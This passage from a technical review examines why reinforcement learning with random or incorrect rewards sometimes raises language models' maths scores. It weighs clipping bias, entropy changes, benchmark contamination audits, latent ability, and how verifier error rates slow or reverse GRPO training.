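Oertell and colleagues found such a bias in a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, in this case equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the learner had preferred at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method without clipping, did not. Since the bandit involves no language or pretraining, the bias must come from the algorithm. The experiment does not show how large the effect is in a language model.

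The clipping bias should disappear if the algorithm makes only one update per batch, because every probability ratio is then 1, apart from any rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer. Shao and colleagues' standard setup makes eight updates per batch, and clipping can act on all but the first.

Their measurements fit this account. With random rewards and clipping, the average probability the model assigned to its sampled tokens rose during training, as did the share of answers containing code. Without clipping, the average token probability stayed roughly constant. Shao and colleagues conclude that the bias acts on every model but helps only those whose common habits tend to produce correct answers. The derivation concerns one token at a time, so it remains a conjecture that favoring likely tokens also reinforces a habit such as writing code.

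Shao and colleagues found similar gains in runs with very rare rewards, but these are harder to explain by clipping. When the chance of a reward is 0.001, $\mu$ falls from 0.48 to about 0.004. A question that contributes then usually has no other contributing question before it in the batch, so its ratios should stay close to 1, leaving very little to clip, unless momentum in the optimizer is still moving the weights.

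### How large the clipping correction is

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, repeated the random-reward experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used the DeepScaleR questions, groups of 16, a clip range of 0.2 and the same learning rate as Shao and colleagues, $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, or four tokens in an answer of 4,096, and never more than 0.2%.

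They then compared the size of two quantities for an answer of $L$ tokens. The raw term is the objective without clipping, and the correction is the amount that the upper limit changes it:

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\rho_t A, \qquad C = \sum_{t:\,\rho_t > 1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A$$

Chen and colleagues proved that, for their training settings, the average magnitude of $N$ is at least about 17 times that of $C$. They conclude that the clipping bias cannot provide a meaningful learning signal.

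The ratio alone doesn't support that conclusion, because under random rewards the raw term is as often positive as negative. Its effects largely cancel over many updates, whereas a bias with a consistent direction accumulates. Suppose each update consists of a step of size 17 in a random direction and a step of size 1 in a fixed direction. After $n$ updates, the random steps have typically moved the model a distance of $17\sqrt{n}$ and the fixed steps a distance of $n$. These distances are equal after 289 updates. Shao and colleagues' runs of 300 steps had 2,400 updates, which would give a distance of about 830 for the random steps and 2,400 for the fixed ones.

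The random steps also spread over a huge number of directions in weight space, so their effect along the direction of the bias is smaller still. But this calculation probably overstates the bias in other ways. The true ratio may be far above the bound of 17, and $C$ measures the total size of the correction, including parts that cancel. If only a tenth of the correction had a consistent direction, the two distances would be equal after about 29,000 updates instead of 289.

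The ratio also compares values of the objective, while training follows its gradient. Clipping a token just above the upper limit changes the value very little but removes the token's entire upward gradient. To measure the bias directly, researchers would have to take the gradients that clipping removes, average them over many batches, and check whether they point in a consistent direction.

### Runs without clipping

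Chen and colleagues' training runs are better evidence than their ratio. Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on MATH-500 under random rewards, while some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it could still contribute to gains in runs that use it.

Six more runs used a tighter clip range of 0.15, and another six used 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones converged to about 70% with either range. If clipping drove the gains, a tighter range might have changed the results more. The 70% score is close to what the untrained model reached with placeholder text as its prompt.

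With groups of 8 instead of 16, most runs improved, but the results varied more. Smaller groups are more likely to have lopsided rewards by chance, which makes individual updates more erratic.

Shao and colleagues had seen high scores in some unclipped runs too, but no meaningful gain on average. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about the average, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. If unclipped runs had a standard deviation of 10 points and each team had six of them, the teams' averages could differ by 11 points by chance.

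Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompt explains some of the conflict. They write that Shao and colleagues' prompt lacked the instruction to put the final answer in a box. But the original preprint lists Qwen's default system prompt, which includes that instruction, so this explanation is doubtful.

The differences from Oertell and colleagues' experiment are clearer. Chen and colleagues point out that it used a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-7}$, a fifth of theirs, and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. It also used smaller batches and different training questions. The lower learning rate may explain why RLOO, which doesn't clip, left performance flat there, while unclipped GRPO often improved it in Chen and colleagues' runs. The average update is zero in both cases, but a random walk with steps a fifth as long takes about 25 times as many steps to cover the same distance.

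A clearer test would be to train the same model with both limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, and neither. The prompt, learning rate and number of updates would have to stay the same, and each version would need enough seeds to measure its average.

### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues propose that clipping mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over its options:

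$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Two options at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 85% to 15% has an entropy of 0.42. In the random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the effect of each limit separately. For a simplified version of the update with random rewards, the change in entropy at one point in the text is proportional to

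$$P_{\mathrm{low}}\,(S_{\mathrm{low}} - H) \;-\; P_{\mathrm{high}}\,(S_{\mathrm{high}} - H)$$

$P_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{high}}$ are the probabilities that a sampled token is beyond the lower or upper limit. $S_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{high}}$ are the average surprise, $-\log\pi(a)$, of the tokens beyond each limit, and $H$ is the average surprise of all tokens.

A pretrained model usually gives most of the probability to a few tokens, and the tokens that cross a limit tend to be less likely than average. Both brackets are then positive, so the lower limit raises entropy by keeping unlikely tokens from falling further, and the upper limit reduces it by keeping them from rising. Entropy fell in Chen and colleagues' runs with both limits set to 0.2, so the upper limit had the larger effect if those runs follow this formula.

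Entropy can also change without clipping, through the random steps themselves. Chen and colleagues calculated the average change for one update of size $\eta$ in a simplified model:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\;\Phi\;\eta^2$$

$\Phi$ depends on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. With two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely one has a probability below about 82%, and rises if it is above that. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested by sampling 64 answers to each of 500 training questions. $\Phi$ was negative for 358 of the questions, which is consistent with the rising entropy in the unclipped runs.

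Lower entropy can raise accuracy only if the model already tends towards the right answer. For example, training might square the probabilities of two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The right answer would then rise to 69% if it started at 60%, but fall to 31% if it started at 40%. Entropy would fall by the same amount in both cases.

Chen and colleagues got a similar result with harder questions. When they replaced the DeepScaleR questions with past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much over 20 passes through the data. In one run, entropy fell and the final model was worse. Without clipping, entropy rose, and again some runs improved while others declined. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall whether entropy increases or decreases.

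Park and colleagues instead treat falling entropy as the consistent cause of change under random rewards. Accuracy rose in many of the unclipped runs while entropy was increasing, which is hard to reconcile with this view. Their analysis of how each limit affects entropy does not depend on that claim.

### Whether accurate models lose less

Chen and colleagues' own explanation concerns how many of the answers in a group are correct. Suppose $n_c$ of $G$ answers are right. With correct rewards, each right answer receives 1 and the group's average is $n_c/G$. Before division by the standard deviation, the total advantage of the right answers is

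$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

Assigning rewards by coin toss leaves some right answers without a reward and rewards some wrong ones. Chen and colleagues define the loss as the total advantage that the right answers would have received with correct rewards, minus the total they actually received. For $n_c$ right answers in a group of $G$, the average loss is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, and its variance is a quarter of that.

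In a group of 16 answers, 12 of them right, correct rewards would give the right answers a total advantage of $12 \times 0.25 = 3$. Coin-toss rewards would typically go to six of the 12 right answers and two of the four wrong ones. The group's average reward would then be 0.5, the right answers' total advantage would be $6 - 12 \times 0.5 = 0$, and the loss would be 3. If five right answers and three wrong ones were rewarded instead, the average would still be 0.5, but the total would be −1 and the loss would be 4.

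| Right answers out of 16 | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

When more than eight answers are right, the loss shrinks as the model improves. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why models that started near 70% accuracy had smoother training curves than models that started near 50%, and why stronger models are more likely to gain.

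The formula supports the claim about smoothness better than the claim about gains. The average loss exactly equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given right answers, so the average advantage of right answers under random rewards is zero at every level of accuracy. A model that is right 14 times in 16 loses little because it had little to learn from the group, so its smaller loss is not a gain. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model that is right twice in 16 loses just as little.

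Chen and colleagues try to separate strong models from weak ones by comparing two kinds of reward error. They prove that when most answers are right, more of the loss comes from groups in which unrewarded right answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones. With 12 right answers, about 96% of groups are of this kind, simply because there are more right answers that can go unrewarded.

Attributing the loss to individual mistakes gives a different result. In this group, an average of six right answers go unrewarded, each adding 0.25 to the loss, and an average of two wrong answers are rewarded, each adding 0.75. Each kind of mistake therefore contributes 1.5. The two contributions are equal for any number of right answers, so there is no obvious reason for random rewards to favour a strong model.

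Chen and colleagues found gains in some stronger models. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of DeepSeek's distilled models, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model also improved, by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make comparable gains. On the AIME training questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B both improved steadily in the early passes.

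These results show that gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen2.5-Math models. They are weaker evidence that accuracy is the reason, because the models also differ in size, training data and answer length. QwQ-32B also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so its result is little evidence about other model families.

Shorter answers may also explain the distilled Llama model's gain. Its starting score was low compared with the 84.9% that DeepSeek's much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model averaged on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' common setup. That setup allowed 32,768 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 for the clipped run of the Llama model. If this limit cut off many of the model's answers before training, a random drift towards shorter answers could have raised its score without improving its mathematics.

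Chen and colleagues also use the Llama result to argue that contamination can't explain the gains, but their paper is inconsistent about whether Llama is contaminated. The main text reports contamination on MATH-500 in both the model's base and its teacher, while an appendix describes the Llama family as uncontaminated. The weaker Qwen model's failure to gain suggests that contamination alone is not enough, but contamination may still have contributed to the gains in models that improved.

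The number of right answers in each group can't be the whole explanation either, since the two checkpoints in Mao and colleagues' fixed-rollout experiment gained different amounts from identical answers and rewards.

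## Tests for memorised benchmarks and for latent ability

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. If a model solves more problems after training on such rewards, whatever it needed to solve them must already have been in the model or in the prompts. Some researchers think the model had memorised benchmark questions and answers during pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to reproduce them (the contamination account). Others think the model could already solve problems of that kind, including new ones, but often failed to do so (the latent-ability account). The two accounts predict different results on questions the model has never seen.

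### Completing questions from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization* audits models by giving them the first 40, 60 or 80% of a benchmark question and letting them continue it, with greedy decoding and no chat template. The researchers counted how often a model wrote the rest of the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. The table shows the results for 60%, next to the accuracy on complete questions.

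| Model | Benchmark | Completed the question exactly | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from the full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC (83 questions) | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME'24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME'25 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
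| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The LiveMathBench version in the table dates from May 2025 and is newer than both models. In one MATH-500 example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question with the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama completed the same words as a different question.

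A model can sometimes guess how a question ends. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama each completed 5% of LiveMathBench questions exactly. Guessing cannot explain Qwen's result on MATH-500, where it completed 54.6% of questions from only the first 60% of the text. The audit is convincing evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data. Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 80%, so its training data probably contained some of them too.

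Completing truncated questions is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the answers than that it had memorised the questions. Given the first 80% of each AIME'24 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 exactly but gave only four correct answers. On MATH-500, it may often have reconstructed the question from memory and then worked out the answer. The comparison with Llama's answers is also weak evidence, because the base Llama model solved just 1.6% of the questions even when given them in full. Llama's instruct version is a better comparison. It solved 43.6% of the full questions, and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each.

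The newer Qwen3 base models gave similar results. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem's text, but the further-trained version completed only 7.4%. A low completion rate after further training therefore doesn't show that the base model was free of contamination. The problem affects much of the literature on faulty rewards, since *Checking the Checkers* found that 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen.

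### The score without a chat template

*Reasoning or Memorization* also repeats Shao and colleagues' experiment. Random and incorrect rewards again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 50.6% with its official chat template and 72.2% without it, using greedy decoding.

That 21.6-point difference almost equals the gain that Shao and colleagues reported for random rewards, and their model trained on random rewards scored slightly below what the untrained model scored without a template. Much of the apparent gain therefore looks like recovery from a prompt format that a base model had never learned to use. Their model trained on correct rewards scored about 6 points above the untrained model's score without a template, although the two scores come from different setups.

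The researchers interpret the recovery as recall of memorised material. Their results suggest another explanation, because the template also lowers scores on questions the model cannot have memorised. The table gives averages over 16 sampled answers per question.

| Benchmark | Without template | With template | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.5% | 48.8% | 29% |
| AMC | 49.5% | 35.3% | 29% |
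| AIME'24 | 18.3% | 11.5% | 37% |
| AIME'25 | 6.9% | 3.5% | 49% |
| LiveMathBench | 9.5% | 5.8% | 39% |

The model lost at least as large a share of its starting score on the two newer tests as on the older ones. A model that learned to handle the template would therefore regain points on new questions too, without recalling memorised answers.

This is also relevant to the small effect that Shao and colleagues' spurious rewards had on AIME'25. The template lowers the model's score there by only 3.3 points, so even a full recovery would look like a small gain.

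### New arithmetic problems

To remove contamination altogether, the researchers built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic problems. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes that they form. It then joins shorter expressions with a randomly chosen operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) until the expression has the required number of steps, from 1 to 20. One five-step problem is

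$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 = 8586.00036544592$$

A model hardly ever gets every digit right, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be zero. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 would earn 0.9998. An answer of 8600 loses the whole first half of the credit and almost none of the second, so it earns 0.499. Even 8000 earns 0.466. A model can thus collect nearly half the reward by getting the rough size of the result, and the reward curves do not measure accuracy in the same way as a MATH-500 score.

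The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 problems for training and 300 for testing in each case. The type of reward made a large difference:

- With **correct rewards**, performance rose steadily. It passed the level that the untrained model reached when the researchers kept the best of 16 answers to each problem.
- With **random rewards**, training was unstable. Performance stayed near its starting level or improved slightly, and the improvement faded on ten-step problems.
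- With **inverted rewards**, which pay $1-r$, performance collapsed quickly.

Incorrect majority-vote labels gave much the same result as random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with correct rewards, but did not exceed its own best-of-16 level.

The paper concludes that these results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation for the gains on MATH-500. The results show that random rewards fail to help a capable mathematics model on at least one kind of new problem. But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than contamination. Its problems are long chains of exact decimal arithmetic, which may not use the habits that help with competition questions, such as writing a solution as code. The model was also far from solving them reliably, so there may have been little latent ability to bring out. The small improvement on five-step problems, which the researchers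 attribute to learning the format, would be hard to distinguish from a small gain in ability.

The models' outputs and internal computations provide other evidence for recall. The researchers compared answers from before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. After training with random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They attribute the difference to memorised answers. However, two attempts at a long decimal calculation will share fewer words once one digit differs, even if neither model has memorised anything.

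In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that after a Qwen2.5 model was trained on spurious rewards, its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, fell for the answers but rose for the prompts. They traced the retrieval of memorised solutions to layers 18 to 20 by replacing internal signals and reading intermediate layers as predictions, and found that later layers adapt to the retrieved signal. This makes recall a credible cause of gains on contaminated questions. According to Mao and colleagues, however, the same work found smaller gains on LiveMathBench and tentatively attributed them to formatting or to ability the model already had.

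### When weak training signals are enough

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, dispute that contamination is the main cause. They argue that unusual training methods work when a model is already strong at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure this strength with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimate is

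$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 16 sampled answers are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% but pass@8 is 77%. A model can therefore score high on pass@8 even though most of its answers are wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. Their tests included the Operation part of the KOR-Bench reasoning benchmark, where both models had a high pass@k. In a partial-question audit like the one above, neither model completed any Operation question exactly. SynLogic is a set of puzzles that were very hard for both models.

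| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Format reward | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
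| One selected question | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every column. Random rewards, incorrect labels and training on one question helped mainly where Wu and colleagues had rated the model as strong. Their main evidence against the contamination account is that Qwen gained 26.4 points on Operation with random rewards, despite no sign of contamination.

Training on a single question gave Qwen about 80% of its full gain on MATH-500. The selected question asked how many positive divisors 9240 and 13860 have in common. A randomly chosen question also raised the score, to 58.7%, so the choice of question mattered less than earlier work had suggested. On logic puzzles, training a model on one puzzle it could sometimes solve improved its performance on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types.

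Wu and colleagues also tested negative-only training, which uses only the updates that make wrong answers less likely. Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH-500 this way, close to the 71.0% from ordinary training. On SynLogic it stayed at 1.5%, while training on correct answers alone raised it to 24.8%. Negative-only training probably failed on SynLogic because making a wrong answer less likely mostly raises the probability of answers that are already likely, so a correct answer that the model almost never produces gains almost nothing.

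The general pattern is plausible, but several of the scores are doubtful. Qwen's starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500 is close to the 40.0% that *Reasoning or Memorization* reports for the same model with a chat template. Without the template, the untrained model scored 67.6%, which is higher than its score after Wu and colleagues trained it on random rewards. Shao and colleagues had also found no clear gain for this model from random rewards.

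The Operation scores have a more serious problem. For Qwen's logic training, Wu and colleagues selected a single puzzle, which the model never solved. The reward stayed at zero for all 300 steps, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce, and entropy and answer length barely changed. Yet the Operation score rose from 27.2% to 69.2%, a larger gain than random rewards produced. The untrained model may have been tested under worse conditions than the trained ones, or the table may contain an error. Until someone explains this result, the gain from random rewards on Operation is weak evidence for latent ability.

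High pass@k on an older benchmark also cannot distinguish latent ability from memorisation. A model that has memorised an answer will produce it in some of its samples, so contamination raises pass@k too.

### Random rewards on generated word problems

Mao and colleagues provide better evidence that memorised answers are not necessary. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. A checkpoint from OLMo 2's mid-training stage had already been trained on similar word problems, but it is unlikely to have memorised the answers to these.

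They trained each of 37 checkpoints with correct rewards, using four seeds, and with random rewards, using eight. They describe three stages. A dormant checkpoint hardly improves with either reward. A receptive one improves with correct rewards but not much with random ones. An autodidactic (self-taught) one can make large gains with both. The table shows averages for five checkpoints, calculated from the scores of individual runs.

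| Checkpoint (tokens of training) | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best run, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| Mid-training, +5 billion | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| Mid-training, +13 billion | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 20.0% |
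| Mid-training, +50 billion | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

The change from dormant to receptive is clear and does not depend on picking the best run. Two pretraining checkpoints both started at 3.5% accuracy, but with correct rewards the earlier one gained 1.8 points on average and the later one 27.6. Their starting accuracy therefore did not indicate how much each could learn.

The autodidactic stage is much less stable. Four of the 12 mid-training checkpoints got worse on average with random rewards. The mean gain over all 12 was 3.7 points, slightly less than at the end of pretraining. The results were more spread out, however. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% accuracy or more, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training did.

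The fixed-rollout experiment described earlier gives the strongest evidence of an average gain. It trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same answers and random rewards. The updates did not use clipping, so clipping cannot have caused the gains.

The mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average from its own answers. The t-interval for that average over the 16 runs is 5 to 22 points, and 13 of the runs ended above the starting score. Random rewards therefore improved this model on new problems, both on average and in its best run.

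The comparison between the two checkpoints is less certain. The difference in mean gains was 10.7 points with answers from the mid-training checkpoint (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0) and 3.9 points with answers from the pretraining checkpoint (−5.1 to 14.8, which includes zero). Of the six statistical tests Mao and colleagues planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, than the pretraining checkpoint's when both learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers. The tests of whether it improved more, or more often, were not significant. The mid-training checkpoint in this experiment was the one with the largest average gain of the 12.

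The results also depend on how answers are extracted. Some models answer a question and then invent another one, and the main scoring program may pick a number from the invented part. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the next question, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%, the reverse of their order under the main program. By this measure, random-reward training on its own answers raised the mid-training checkpoint to an average of 39.3%, only about the level the pretraining checkpoint had reached without any reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues caution that they have not validated this second scoring rule.

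### Average gains and best runs

The random-token experiment described earlier gives very different results depending on whether we report the best run or the average. When the prompt kept its mathematics instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, but the average was 17.5%, 3 points below the starting score. Four runs gained more than 10 points, while eight ended at 5% or lower. Without the instruction, the average was 20.4% and no run gained or lost more than 10 points.

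The instruction therefore made the model's score vary far more, and the statistical evidence for this is strong, but the 32 runs do not show that it made improvement more likely. The prompts without the instruction also used a different pool of random tokens, which excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve", so the instruction may not be the only cause of the difference.

The contrast is even sharper on a task that gives the model a list of invented facts and asks where an invented person lives, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Each row summarises eight runs with random rewards.

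| Mid-training checkpoint | Before training | Average after training | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 billion tokens | 55.0% | 18.2% | 81.0% |
| +13 billion | 66.0% | 39.8% | 79.5% |
| +26 billion | 49.5% | 18.4% | 35.0% |
| +50 billion | 46.5% | 39.4% | 81.0% |

Random rewards lowered average accuracy at all four checkpoints, although the best run showed an improvement at three of them. The highest score rises with the number of runs and the spread of their scores, even when the average stays the same. For normally distributed scores, the best of eight runs is typically 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 32 is typically 2.1.

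Mao and colleagues measure potential as an expected score, but their figures of checkpoint development mostly plot maximum scores. A single excellent run proves that a small change to the weights can produce a model that solves these problems, but picking out that run uses information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among 32 runs adds at most five bits of information, though they note that even one bit can separate a very good model from a very poor one.

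The average also rose in some other cases. A checkpoint from late in OLMo 3's mid-training rose from 30.0% on the word problems to an average of 47.7% over eight runs, and four of those runs gained more than 10 points. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that random rewards can improve some checkpoints on new problems, while the same procedure harms others from the same stage of training.

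### Separating recall from ability

Contamination explains why Qwen models can complete partial questions from old benchmarks, and it could also explain why spurious gains are larger on old tests than on new ones. Latent ability can explain the average gains on generated word problems, which contamination cannot, and it is consistent with the success of single-question training and the large effect of prompts on untrained models. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence for the ability is the gain it is meant to explain. Both explanations could hold for the same model, since it can learn both a method and particular answers from worked solutions in its pretraining data.

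To separate recall from latent ability, researchers need questions that differ only in whether the model has seen them. They could change the numbers in MATH-500 questions, so that each keeps its method but has a new answer. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still wrote code when the numbers in a familiar question changed, so it could use that habit on both versions. A team would train the model on random rewards with many seeds and score it on both sets before and after training, with and without the chat template. Scores should rise mainly on the original questions if the gain comes from recall, and by similar amounts on both sets if it comes from latent ability. Comparing the two gains would cancel out any luck in a training run that helps both sets equally.

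Changing the numbers can also make a question harder. A more expensive experiment avoids this by controlling the training data of an open model such as OLMo 2. Researchers would write new problems, add a random half of them with solutions to the mid-training data, and hold back the rest. The two halves would be equally difficult on average. After random-reward training, any extra gain on the included half compared with the held-back half would measure recall. The gain on the held-back half would come from latent ability or better formatting. A run with a format-only reward could help to distinguish these two causes.

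## Training with measured amounts of label error

Most reward code is more accurate than random rewards but still grades some answers incorrectly, because the answer key contains mistakes or the checking program misreads an answer. Several studies from 2026 trained models with known amounts of such error and measured how much it reduced the models' accuracy.

### Two error rates and their difference

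A checker makes a false positive when it rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of right answers that earn a reward, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that do. With rewards of 1 and 0, these are also the average rewards of a right and a wrong answer. Their difference is

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

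$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a checker that inverts every verdict.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so $J$, the difference between the two rates, is 0.7. In a group of eight answers, two of them right, it gives an average of 1.8 rewards to right answers and 1.2 to wrong ones. The group's average reward is 0.375. Before division by the standard deviation, a right answer has an average advantage of $0.9 - 0.375 = 0.525$ and a wrong one $0.2 - 0.375 = -0.175$. With a perfect checker, the advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25. The errors shrink both advantages to 0.7 times these values, but the update still favours right answers even though 40% of the rewards go to wrong ones.

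Real checkers vary widely in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that reliability varied by 41 points across widely used mathematics checkers, mostly because of how the checkers handled spaces. Tests for code have similar faults. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 19.5% of the groups that contributed to GRPO updates came from tasks whose tests rejected valid solutions.

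### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how such errors should affect GRPO. In their simplest model, $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and it changes during training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, errors included. Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change.

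Rad and colleagues conclude that errors change the rate of learning but not its outcome as long as $J$ is positive, and they estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The slowdown can be much greater late in training, when, by their formulas, cutting the model's remaining error rate tenfold multiplies the training time by about three with a perfect checker but by ten with one that makes false negatives.

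The derivation assumes small updates, fresh rollouts, no $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty and a model that sometimes answers correctly. It also assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on what it contains. With a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty, the model settles at an error rate that depends on $J$, so a worse checker also lowers final accuracy.

To test the prediction, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipped the tests' verdicts at set rates. Each row is the average of five runs. The untrained model scored about 12.8%.

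| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. The runs don't test whether all checkers with a positive $J$ lead to the same final accuracy, because training stopped while the gaps were still large.

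The formula may explain why the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ. For a model that is correct about 13% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. The collapse in the last row is far larger than expected from a $J$ of −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a deteriorating model writes longer answers that exceed the token limit and receive no reward, which lowers $J$ further.

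### Errors with the same rate but different effects

The pattern of the errors also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems and flipped 10% of the rewards in two ways, both with $J = 0.8$. The final validation score was 88.3% when they flipped whole groups at once and 86.3% when they flipped individual rollouts, compared with 88.4% for clean training. The 86.3% figure is based on only two runs.

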